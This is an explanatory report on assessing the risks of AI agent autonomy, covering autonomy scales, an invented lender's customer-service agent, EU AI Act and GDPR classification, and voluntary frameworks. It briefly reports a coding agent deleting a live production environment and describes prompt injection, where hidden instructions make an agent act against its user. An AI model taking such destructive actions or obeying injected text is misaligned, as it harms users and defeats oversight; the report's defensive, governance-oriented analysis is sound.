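# Assessing the Risks of AI Autonomy: Safety, Accountability and User Control

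## What autonomy means in an AI system

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as e-mail, databases, payments or code. Many current agents have a large language model at their core, with software around it that lets it use these tools. The less an agent involves its user, the more autonomy it has. Assessing the risks of that autonomy means finding out what the agent can do unasked, what could go wrong, who could stop it, and who is accountable for the damage. The companies that build agents and the organisations that use them are responsible for this assessment, and regulators and auditors check on both.

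Suppose a company has charged a customer twice. One AI system drafts a letter promising a refund, which a clerk reviews before sending. Another looks up the account, calculates the refund and pays it. Both systems may use the same model and calculate the same amount, right or wrong. If the amount is wrong, the clerk can correct it in the draft, but the second system has already paid the money, and somebody has to notice the error before the company can ask for it back. The second system need not be more capable than the first. It is more autonomous because it has access to the payment system and can use it without anyone's approval.

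### Autonomy, agency and capability

An AI system's autonomy is distinct from its agency. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without involving its user. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" can mean just an impetus to act. For an assessor, agency comes down to the range of actions a system can take, which depends largely on its tools and access rights. Much earlier writing uses the two words interchangeably, so a developer who claims to have "limited the autonomy" of a product may have removed a tool or added a check, and it helps to ask which.

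Feng and colleagues use two examples to distinguish agency from autonomy. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, since it cannot even browse the web, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background, doing large numbers of sums unsupervised. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for its user's feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Neither agent is safer by definition. The calculator agent can make thousands of mistakes before anyone checks, though they do no harm until someone relies on them. The agent with many tools can do serious damage in one step if its user approves requests too readily. An organisation can adjust either property, but removing a tool is probably more reliable than requiring approval, because it still works when the person approving is tired.

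A third property, capability, is how well the system performs its tasks. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers measure agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) equate capability with performance on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose a system's autonomy independently of its capability, for example by making a very capable agent consult its user before every action or by letting a mediocre one run alone on a simple, well-bounded job. They concede that capability influences autonomy in practice. Although the two are defined separately, both affect risk, since a weak agent left alone on a hard task will fail more often. The distinction means that a buyer cannot tell from a benchmark score how freely a product will act, but Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

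### Five levels, named after the user's role

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the role left to the user, the person who gives the system a task and can direct it. They hold everything else constant. In each case, the user asks the same agent, with the same model and tools, to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At level 1 the user is an **operator**. The user plans the research and does most of it, while the agent helps on demand, for example by suggesting search queries, summarising a report or completing a line of code. The agent may propose an action but doesn't take it until the user accepts. The user controls the whole workflow throughout, so never has to take control back from the agent. Feng and colleagues think this level suits high-stakes expert work, where an inaccurate action has serious consequences or the absence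 of a human would cause legal problems.

At level 2, the user is a **collaborator** who shares both the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly, for example to keep the hypotheses and data analysis and assign the reading to the agent. They work in parallel on a shared document, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time, such as when it loops endlessly on a search or invents references.

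At level 3, the agent plans and acts over longer stretches, and the user becomes a **consultant** who supplies preferences and expertise when the agent asks for them. The user can comment, pause the agent, and request changes to earlier steps, but may not be able to take over or edit the output by hand. The step from level 2 to level 3 is larger than the numbering suggests because the user now sends messages about the document instead of working on it directly.

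At level 4 the user is an **approver**. The agent shows its plan but does not ask for comments on it. It contacts the user only when it cannot continue alone, because it lacks a password, has reached a dead end or is about to take an action that requires a signature. The user can specify beforehand which actions need consent. Each of these actions is an approval point, a step at which the system must wait for a person's consent. A level 3 agent might ask what the finished report should achieve, whereas a level 4 agent has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to approve it. Feng and colleagues warn that users who are otherwise little involved in the work may approve without reading, and that the agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential.

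Level 5 leaves the user as an **observer**. The agent plans, acts and works its own way around obstacles. The user can read the activity log and pull an emergency off-switch, and that is all. Feng and colleagues allow that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors compound over many steps. They see a case for level 5 in a closed environment that shields the outside world from the agent's actions, or where the material is so complex that a user's corrections would make the result worse. (Some researchers hold that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents at all.)

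At the top of this scale, the agent never consults the user and the user cannot steer it, but one can be true without the other. A company could let an agent send emails without asking and still give its staff a button to hold back an individual email. Such an agent has no obvious place among the five levels, but it does fit on the four-step scale of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Lassiter and Bent reproduce. The OECD places a system that acts unless a human stops it between one that waits for approval and one that acts with no human involvement. An assessor who uses the five levels should therefore also record what the user can do without being prompted by the agent.

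The word "user" can also mislead, because Feng and colleagues apply it to whoever issues the request, including another AI agent. An agent that waits for another agent's consent would count as level 4 on their scale, even if no person has looked at anything.

### Older scales, and what one number leaves out

Engineers have graded automation by level for almost fifty years. In a 1978 Massachusetts Institute of Technology report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank studied how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, with a computer doing part of the work. Their scale has ten levels. At the lowest level, the human makes every decision without help. Around the middle, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and one level higher, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes in time. At the highest level, the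 computer decides and acts while ignoring the human.

Twenty-two years later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added a second dimension to the ladder in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They distinguished four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation for each function. The refund system from the opening example might collect account records without supervision but leave a clerk to choose the sum. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. For example, a clerk who used to work out refunds might now check them, which is a different task that the clerk may not do well.

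The best-known scale of this kind concerns cars. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of automotive engineers, runs from level 0, no automation, to level 5, full automation. The important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that the driver performs some or all of the driving up to level 2, and that from level 3 upwards the system performs all of it while engaged. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels apply to a vehicle's features and not to the vehicle, since a feature may be switched off or unavailable, although people often speak of a "level 2 car".

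An AI agent's level of autonomy should be described separately for each action, because one agent may be able to take dozens of different actions. For example, an agent might search a database freely, ask before it sends an e-mail, and have no access to payroll. A single level for the whole agent would have to be either an average, which describes none of these actions, or a maximum, which makes the database search sound like a hazard.

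A supplier's claim that a product "operates at level 3" means little unless the supplier names the scale. Lassiter and Bent compare several scales and find that their labels conflict. For example, "consultant" describes the AI's role at level 2 of the scale by Morris and colleagues (2023), but the human's role at level 3 of the one by Feng and colleagues. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted the levels used for driving automation and grade agents by how much of the task they can perform without oversight, so their scale also depends on capability.

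### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender, whose figures here are also invented, plans to deploy a customer-service agent. The agent would answer customers' questions, change payment dates, issue refunds and recommend changes to credit limits. It would issue 2,000 refunds a month, 1,900 small and 100 large. The lender's service team assigns the agent's work and can direct it, so the team is the user for most tasks; a credit officer is the user for credit limits. Customers are affected persons, meaning people who bear the effects of the agent's actions. Feng and colleagues' definition would also make a customer a user when her request sets the agent in motion. But she cannot approve a payment or switch the agent off, and the levels below describe the role of the lender's staff.

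| Action in the invented case | Who plans and who acts | What the lender's staff can do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | The agent does both | Read the transcripts, switch the agent off | 5, observer |
| Changing payment dates | The agent does both, and stops if the lender's rules do not cover a request | Decide the cases on which it stops | 4, approver |
| Small refunds (1,900 a month) | The agent does both | Read the payment log, switch the agent off | 5, observer |
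| Large refunds (100 a month) | The agent prepares the payment and makes it after consent | Approve or reject each one | 4, approver |
| Credit limits | The agent recommends; a credit officer decides and makes the change | Ignore, alter or follow the recommendation | 1, operator |

This describes the lender's initial plan but does not evaluate it. Refunds have two rows because the lender treats small and large refunds differently, although the agent uses the same payment tool for both. Under the plan, a person sees one in twenty refunds before the agent pays them.

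### Risk, and the four things to weigh

Whether the plan is a good one depends on its risks. Risk combines severity, which is how bad a harm would be if it happened, with likelihood, which is how probable it is. Lassiter and Bent report a simple formula for agents, which multiplies the probability that the agent breaks one of its constraints by the expected severity of the breach, weighted 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If eight of a hundred test runs end in a low-severity breach, the risk is 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02. If only two end in a breach but both are high-severity, the risk is also 0.02 (0.02 × 1). A lender might tolerate eight misdirected courtesy e-mails but not two emptied accounts, so it needs to see both factors and not just their product.

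Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has taken all its measures. In the invented case, requiring a clerk's consent reduces the risk from large refunds. The residual risk includes the wrong large refunds that the clerk still approves and the wrong small refunds that nobody catches.

The lender wants more than low risk, so an assessment has to weigh usefulness, safety, accountability and user control. Usefulness is how much work the agent gets done and how well, and safety is how little harm it causes. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation can explain an action and answer for it. User control is the power to direct, stop and correct the system. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent, and they list utility, efficiency, accountability and cost among the things developers trade off.

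Reducing an AI system's usefulness does not always improve safety, accountability and user control together. Suppose the lender required a clerk's consent for all 2,000 refunds. Users would have more control, but the system would be less useful because customers would have to wait and clerks would have twenty times as many refunds to approve. Safety would improve only if the clerks caught mistakes at that pace. Every payment would carry a clerk's name, which looks like accountability, but a clerk with a few seconds per case would have no real chance to judge it. Control can also reduce safety, since a clerk who can override the agent can approve a refund that it rightly refused.

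EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a review by David Kaber of North Carolina State University, who reports the criticism that levels of automation do not identify who is responsible for outcomes. The levels also do not measure danger. Feng and colleagues imagine a safety test in which a level 5 agent earns money on its own while a level 4 agent fails because it lacks its user's consent. A safety framework might rate the level 4 agent as safer, but if the user could give that consent with one easy click, the risks are about the same.

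## Finding out which rules and frameworks apply

The law may already require part of the lender's risk assessment, so the lender should find out which rules cover its agent before it plans any other work. In the European Union, the main source is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed some of its most important duties. An assessor has to establish whether the product is an AI system, whether the Act prohibits its use or classes it as high-risk, and then who owes which duties from what date.

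### Whether it is an AI system, and whether the use is legal

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The Act does not define agents separately. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it does not need to, because its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) compares agents with each element of Article 3(1) and also concludes that they are covered. It interprets "varying levels" as including both agents that need confirmation for every action and agents that never ask for it.

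The lender's agent is therefore an AI system at all five levels. A fixed script that repaid every duplicate charge might not be one, because the definition does not cover every program that automates a decision. The developer of the general-purpose model inside an agent must follow separate rules for that model.

The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

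The European Commission singles out two bans for agents, on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and notes that developers may have to build in safeguards to comply. None of the lender's planned actions is a prohibited practice, but an agent that talks to people about their debts could pressure someone in financial distress into a choice that harms them. The lender should test for this before release.

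### High-risk status depends on purpose

The Act applies its strictest system-level duties to high-risk AI systems, which it defines by use or product class. Annex I covers products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment and the system is either the product itself or a safety component of it. The 2026 amendment clarifies that AI that only assists users or improves performance has no safety function, even inside a regulated product.

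Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system that works in one of these areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes a listed use.

How freely the system acts does not affect the result of this test. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant" for Annex III. A tool that scores loan applicants is high-risk whether it decides alone or a loan officer signs every decision, because its purpose is the same in both cases. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so adding a reviewer does not remove a system from the category.

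The same rule leaves out some very autonomous systems, though they can evidently still do a lot of damage. Nannini and colleagues match common types of agent with the laws they trigger. For an agent that writes and deploys code, they list transparency duties and a cybersecurity law but no high-risk use. Yet *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service.

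Article 7 of the EU AI Act includes how autonomously a system acts, and whether a person can override it, among the criteria for adding a use to the high-risk list in Annex III. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to their risks, autonomy and context of use.

The provider sets an AI system's intended purpose. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. Its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation are all evidence of that purpose. If they present an agent as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A provider that advertises an all-purpose agent to banks could not exclude credit decisions from its purpose just by forbidding them in the terms of service.

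### Exemptions and linked agents

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that meets at least one of four conditions:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
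- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. Software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders could qualify, but not if it also labels them "useful" or "less useful", because that is a value judgement that may affect the decision. Giving an official the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, but recommending an outcome in a particular case is not. Human involvement can help a provider show that a task is narrow or preparatory, but adding a reviewer is not enough by itself.

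The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

Under the draft guidelines, several agents count as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and a component then loses any exemption it could have claimed on its own. A developer therefore would not avoid high-risk status by dividing a credit assessment among such agents, even if each agent's task looked harmless. The Commission explicitly extends this rule to agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions. Functions are excluded only if they are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

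All of this comes from a draft that the Commission published on 19 May 2026. The consultation closed in July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but according to Legal 500 it had not done so by 20 November. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to start from the guidelines, so a company that classifies its system differently should keep a written explanation.

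### Classifying the lender's agent

The invented lender's agent is high-risk because it recommends changes to credit limits. Point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. The European Commission describes creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to meet their payment obligations, which the agent can hardly avoid evaluating when it recommends a limit. The Commission also counts extending a credit line or credit-card limit among the essential services that point 5(b) protects.

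The exemption does not apply, because the agent profiles each customer to make a specific recommendation about her. Having a credit officer make every decision does not change this. The answer would change if the lender served only companies and assessed only their finances, or if the agent's main purpose were to detect fraud.

The only action that makes the agent high-risk is therefore the one at level 1, the lowest level of autonomy. The 1,900 small refunds it pays at level 5 match no use in Annex III.

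Answering questions is also outside point 5(b). The draft guidelines exclude customer support that explains a credit application, or even how particular answers may affect the chance of approval, as long as the system takes no part in the assessment. Changing payment dates is probably outside too if the agent only applies the lender's fixed rules. If it judged whether a customer could afford to pay on the new date, it would come close to evaluating creditworthiness.

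The lender could try moving credit limits to a separate system so that the customer-service agent is no longer high-risk. Whether that works depends on what information passes between them. Suppose a customer tells the service agent she has lost her job, the agent records this in her file, and the credit system reads the file before recommending a lower limit. The service agent has then contributed to the recommendation, and the Commission would probably treat the two as one system.

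The lender may not need to split the agent. For a credit-scoring system with several purposes, the draft guidelines limit the compliance assessment to the high-risk purpose. If the same approach applies here, the lender would not have to assess refunds against the high-risk requirements. But refunds are the action the agent performs most freely, and the lender would then have to examine them on its own initiative, not because of the Act.

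### Who has duties, and from when

The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. According to the law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2026), it must manage the product's risks, prepare technical documentation, assess whether the system conforms to the Act, declare that it does, and register it. A deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, must manage the risks of that use, for example by informing the people subject to decisions and assigning competent staff to oversee the system. The lender is a deployer in any case. It would also be the provider if it had the agent developed under its own name, or if it bought a general-purpose agent and used it to assess credit.

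The high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, including the lender's, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The Parliament and Council said they postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement authorities were not ready in time. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so companies should not count on another extension.

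A system in service before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The lender could therefore postpone its duties by launching early, but perhaps not for long, because developers often give agents new tools or replace the underlying model, and either change could be significant enough to end the exemption.

Some duties already apply. The duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026, so the lender's agent needs a clear notice from its first day. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the 2026 amendment makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

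### The risk-management steps in Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life, with regular reviews. The process has four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when the system is used as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may arise from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
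3. Evaluate further risks that emerge from monitoring data once the system is on the market.
4. Adopt measures that address the identified risks.

The provider should first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must then be acceptable. Article 9 does not set a level of acceptable risk, but it requires the provider to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, so the provider cannot choose a pass mark after seeing the results. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

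In the lender's case, one foreseeable risk is that the agent recommends lower limits in certain postcodes and so disadvantages an ethnic minority. As a design measure, the provider could remove postcodes from the data. It could also compare recommendations across groups to catch any remaining bias. A foreseeable misuse is that a busy credit officer accepts every recommendation unread. Training might help, but a warning in the manual would be a weak response if the provider could redesign the screen to show the officer the customer's record before the recommendation.

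Under the EU AI Act, providers can integrate the assessment of AI risks into their existing risk-management systems where appropriate. A lender presumably already has procedures for credit risk and fraud, but these focus on losses to the lender, whereas Article 9 is about harm to other people.

### Two impact assessments for the lender

The provider may know little about the people its system will affect, so Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life or health insurance. The lender must therefore comply even though it is a private company.

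The assessment describes the process in which the lender will use the system, how long and how often the lender will use it, and which groups of people it is likely to affect. It must identify the specific harms those people could suffer, explain how staff will oversee the system, and set out what the lender will do if harm occurs, including how customers can complain. The lender reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The lender must update the assessment if any of this information changes. Since Article 27 is one of the high-risk provisions, the duty starts in December 2027 for Annex III uses.

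Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, already applies and is not limited to AI. It requires a data-protection impact assessment whenever processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. An assessment is always required when automated systems evaluate people systematically and extensively, including by profiling, and the evaluation leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Recommendations on credit limits seem to qualify.

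The organisation that decides why and how to process the data must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them. If the risk would remain high despite those measures, the organisation must consult the data-protection authority before processing begins.

The GDPR's separate restrictions on automated decisions may still apply to the lender even though the credit officer has the final say. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

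The two assessments overlap, and Article 27 allows a deployer to build on a data-protection assessment it has already done. The lender could sensibly prepare them together, but they differ in scope. The Article 27 assessment applies to the high-risk use and covers all fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. The data-protection assessment covers the personal data being processed, however the AI Act classifies the use, so it could also include refunds, because the agent has to read customers' payment histories to handle them.

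### Where the technical standards stand

The Act's requirements are general, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. A provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. This would help the lender's provider, which otherwise has to work out for itself what counts as an acceptable risk or an adequate test.

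The standards are late. The Commission requested them from the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. A standard on quality management came out in October 2026, but the others were still in development.

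Nannini and colleagues reviewed the programme as it stood in January 2026. The drafts cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, data quality and bias. The risk management draft requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when they identify the characteristics that create risk. So although autonomy does not determine whether the lender's agent is high-risk, it would affect how the provider then assesses the agent. Data Protection Report noted in May that the drafts on risk management and cybersecurity were available for public comment. Providers can use the drafts to prepare, as long as they expect changes.

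### How well the Act fits agents

The Commission and its critics disagree less than they seem to. The Commission says the Act's definitions cover agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati accept that the Act applies to agents in principle, but argue that it works badly in practice because legislators drafted it before highly capable agents existed. They identify problems in five areas.

**Performance.** The Act requires accuracy, which assumes that there is a correct answer. In Gardhouse and Oueslati's example, an agent allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and no single allocation is correct. They also find the Act's treatment of robustness too narrow, because it focuses on technical backups and leaves out objectives that shift gradually over a long task.

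**Misuse.** The Act names attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data. It does not mention prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content a system reads, and the system follows them against its user's wishes.

**Privacy.** The Act's data rules are written for a finite dataset that a provider can protect before release. But an agent keeps collecting information as it works and may carry it from one context into another.

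The fundamental-rights assessment leaves out many high-risk uses that seriously affect fairness, such as private employment. Gardhouse and Oueslati also think occasional assessments are inadequate for an agent whose decisions change as it is used, and would prefer continuous monitoring.

**Oversight.** Article 14 requires a way to stop a high-risk system. But stopping an agent may achieve little if it has already sent an irreversible payment, and there may be no safe state for it to return to.

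These objections do not apply equally to every agent. The lender can easily measure accuracy for refunds by checking them against the customer's account. Accuracy is harder to measure for credit limits, because the lender has to balance its profit against the risk that a customer borrows too much. The objection about misuse seems weaker than the others. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use or outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities, and this wording is broad enough to include prompt injection, even though the listed examples are older. The point about irreversible payments is convincing, but it matters most for refunds, which the high-risk rules may not cover.

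Nannini and colleagues are stricter on one question, concluding that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, because these determine which laws apply.

Above all, providers lack guidance. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to explain how to oversee agents, manage the data they continuously collect, and measure accuracy on open-ended tasks. The Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

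### Voluntary frameworks

Several organisations outside the EU's institutions have published frameworks for managing AI risk. None of them binds the lender by itself, though a customer or business partner could require one in a contract. They are most useful for the parts of the agent that the AI Act does not cover.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework divides risk management into governing, mapping, measuring and managing. It recognises that arrangements between people and AI range from fully manual to fully autonomous. It recommends that organisations define the human roles in each arrangement, document how oversight works, and keep a way to override or deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. It does not specify which safeguards a given level of autonomy needs, so the lender would have to decide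 whether large refunds require approval.

NIST began work specifically on agents in January 2026, when it asked for information about how to secure them. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers security, identity and the protocols agents use to work together. A related concept paper considers how organisations could identify agents and authorise their actions. This matters for accountability because a payment log is more useful if it records which agent paid and on whose authority. The initiative develops standards and does not impose duties.

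The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, deals with autonomy more directly than the AI Act does. It advises organisations to assess a proposed use before deployment, considering factors such as whether the agent's actions are reversible, and to limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data accordingly. It also recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints and checking that this approval remains effective, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias). Under this framework, the lender would pay close attention to the refund tool, which moves money without human approval, rather than concentrating on credit limits as it would under the AI Act.

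The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish three relevant standards. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and independent auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, explains how to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and society. The two 2023 standards list the level of automation as a possible source of risk but let the organisation decide how to respond.

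An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives buyers limited assurance about an AI agent. It covers the organisation's management processes, which may be excellent even if a particular agent makes bad decisions. It also gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because only harmonised standards do that.

The OECD published a typology of agentic AI in February 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues, it classifies systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. It helps the lender describe its agent because it separates how freely the agent acts from how much its actions matter, but it includes no guidance on what to do about either.

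| Framework | Is it binding? | Autonomy | Oversight | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes; high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Part of the definition of an AI system; does not decide high-risk status | People must be able to monitor and stop high-risk systems | Separate legal duties for providers and deployers, with fines |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | No | Recognises a range from fully manual to fully autonomous | Define and document oversight; keep a way to deactivate the system | Document roles; senior leaders take responsibility for risk decisions |
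| NIST work on agents (2026) | No; standards in development | Concentrates on agents that act through other systems | Research on agent security | Ways to identify agents and authorise their actions |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI (2026) | No | Limit autonomy, tools and data access before deployment | Human approval at significant checkpoints, with checks that it works | Allocate responsibility within the organisation and with suppliers |
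| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | No, but auditors can certify compliance | Lists level of automation as a source of risk | Set processes for responsible use | Assign roles; top management leads |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | No; guidance | Lists level of automation as a source of risk | Choose controls that suit the risk | Assign responsibility for managing risks |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | No; guidance | Describe what the system does, its intended uses and foreseeable misuse | Record measures against possible harms | Decide who carries out and approves the assessment |
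| OECD typology (2026) | No; descriptive | Distinguishes systems by level of autonomy | No requirement | No requirement |

The lender could comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules and still know very little about the risks of its small refunds. It would do better to assess all the agent's actions with Singapore's questions about reversibility, access and approval, and to add the formal assessments under Articles 9, 27 and 35 where the law requires them.

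## Describing what the system can do and how freely it does it

To judge whether its agent's actions are reversible or need approval, the lender first needs an action inventory, which lists the agent's external actions, data, connected systems and affected people. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with this inventory and call it the provider's "foundational compliance task".

Nannini and colleagues suggest identifying the relevant laws by asking four questions about each tool. Does it process personal data? Does it connect to a physical product that collects data, such as a smart meter? Does it publish or moderate content on an online platform? Does it operate in a regulated sector? The lender would answer yes to the first and last questions. If it is a bank, for example, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act may also impose duties on the agent's supplier that the lender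 would not find in the AI Act.

### Building the inventory

These questions identify laws, but they do not show how much damage an action could do. For a risk assessment, the inventory also needs to record whether each action is reversible, how large its effect could be, and who must consent to it.

A good place to start is the agent's credentials, meaning the keys, passwords and tokens that give it access to other systems. For each credential, an engineer can list the operations it allows as a verb and an object, such as "read a payment history" or "pay money to an account". The engineer then traces which data each operation reads or changes and which systems receive that data. The list of people affected should include those who never contact the agent, such as a customer's joint borrower.

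Whether an action is reversible depends on where the agent works. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) contrast a coding agent, whose changes a programmer can roll back, with an agent whose control commands to a chemical process cannot be reversed. In the lender's case, a clerk can reset a payment date before the next collection, but after the collection the customer may have paid an overdraft fee. An entry marked "reversible" should also give the deadline for reversing the action and name who would do it.

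The greatest possible effect is the worst outcome that the agent's access allows, even if the usual outcome is trivial.

The consent column should name a role, such as "clerk", rather than just note that a human is involved. Nannini and colleagues also criticise the rule "all financial actions require approval" as too coarse, because it treats a routine small payment the same as a large one near the threshold for sanctions checks. The lender's split between small and large refunds spares the clerks some unnecessary approvals. But a rule based only on size would not flag a small refund to an account the customer added yesterday.

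For the invented lender, the inventory might look like this:

| Action | Data | Connected systems | Affected persons | Can anyone undo it? | Greatest possible effect | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Account details, payment history | Customer records, chat, e-mail | The customer; anyone else named in the record | No; staff can only send a correction | The agent reveals one customer's finances to another | Nobody |
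| Change a payment date | Loan terms, due dates | Loan system, direct debits | The customer; any joint borrower | Yes, until the next collection | A missed payment damages the customer's credit record | Nobody if the lender's rules cover the request; otherwise the service team |
| Issue a refund | Payment history, bank details | Payment system | The customer; whoever owns the receiving account | Only if the recipient returns the money | The agent pays out all the money its key can reach | Nobody for small refunds; a clerk for large ones |
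| Recommend a credit limit | Income, debts, payment history | Customer records, the credit officer's screen | The customer; her household | Yes, until the officer acts on it | The customer takes on debt she cannot repay, or loses credit unfairly | The credit officer |

Refunds have a single row because the agent makes all of them with the same payment tool. Small and large refunds differ in the consent they require, so that difference belongs in the last column.

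A list of single actions can miss dangers that arise when an agent combines them. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with *k* tools can follow up to *k*ⁿ different paths in *n* steps. Five tools and four steps already allow 625 paths, so nobody can test every path of a larger agent. They report a simpler check, the "rule of 2", which the Spanish data-protection authority adopted in its February 2026 guidance on agents. Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should not do all three of the following: read untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take actions that affect people. The lender's agent does all three whenever it pays a small refund, because it reads a customer's message, looks up her payment history and sends money.

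### Access rights and the written purpose

The lender may instruct the agent to wait for a clerk before paying a large refund, but if the agent holds a payment key that works for any amount, the agent can still pay without waiting. Nannini and colleagues argue that a written instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may not follow it, for instance after a prompt injection. They would instead give an agent that summarises e-mails read-only access to the inbox, so that it cannot send or delete anything, whatever its instructions are.

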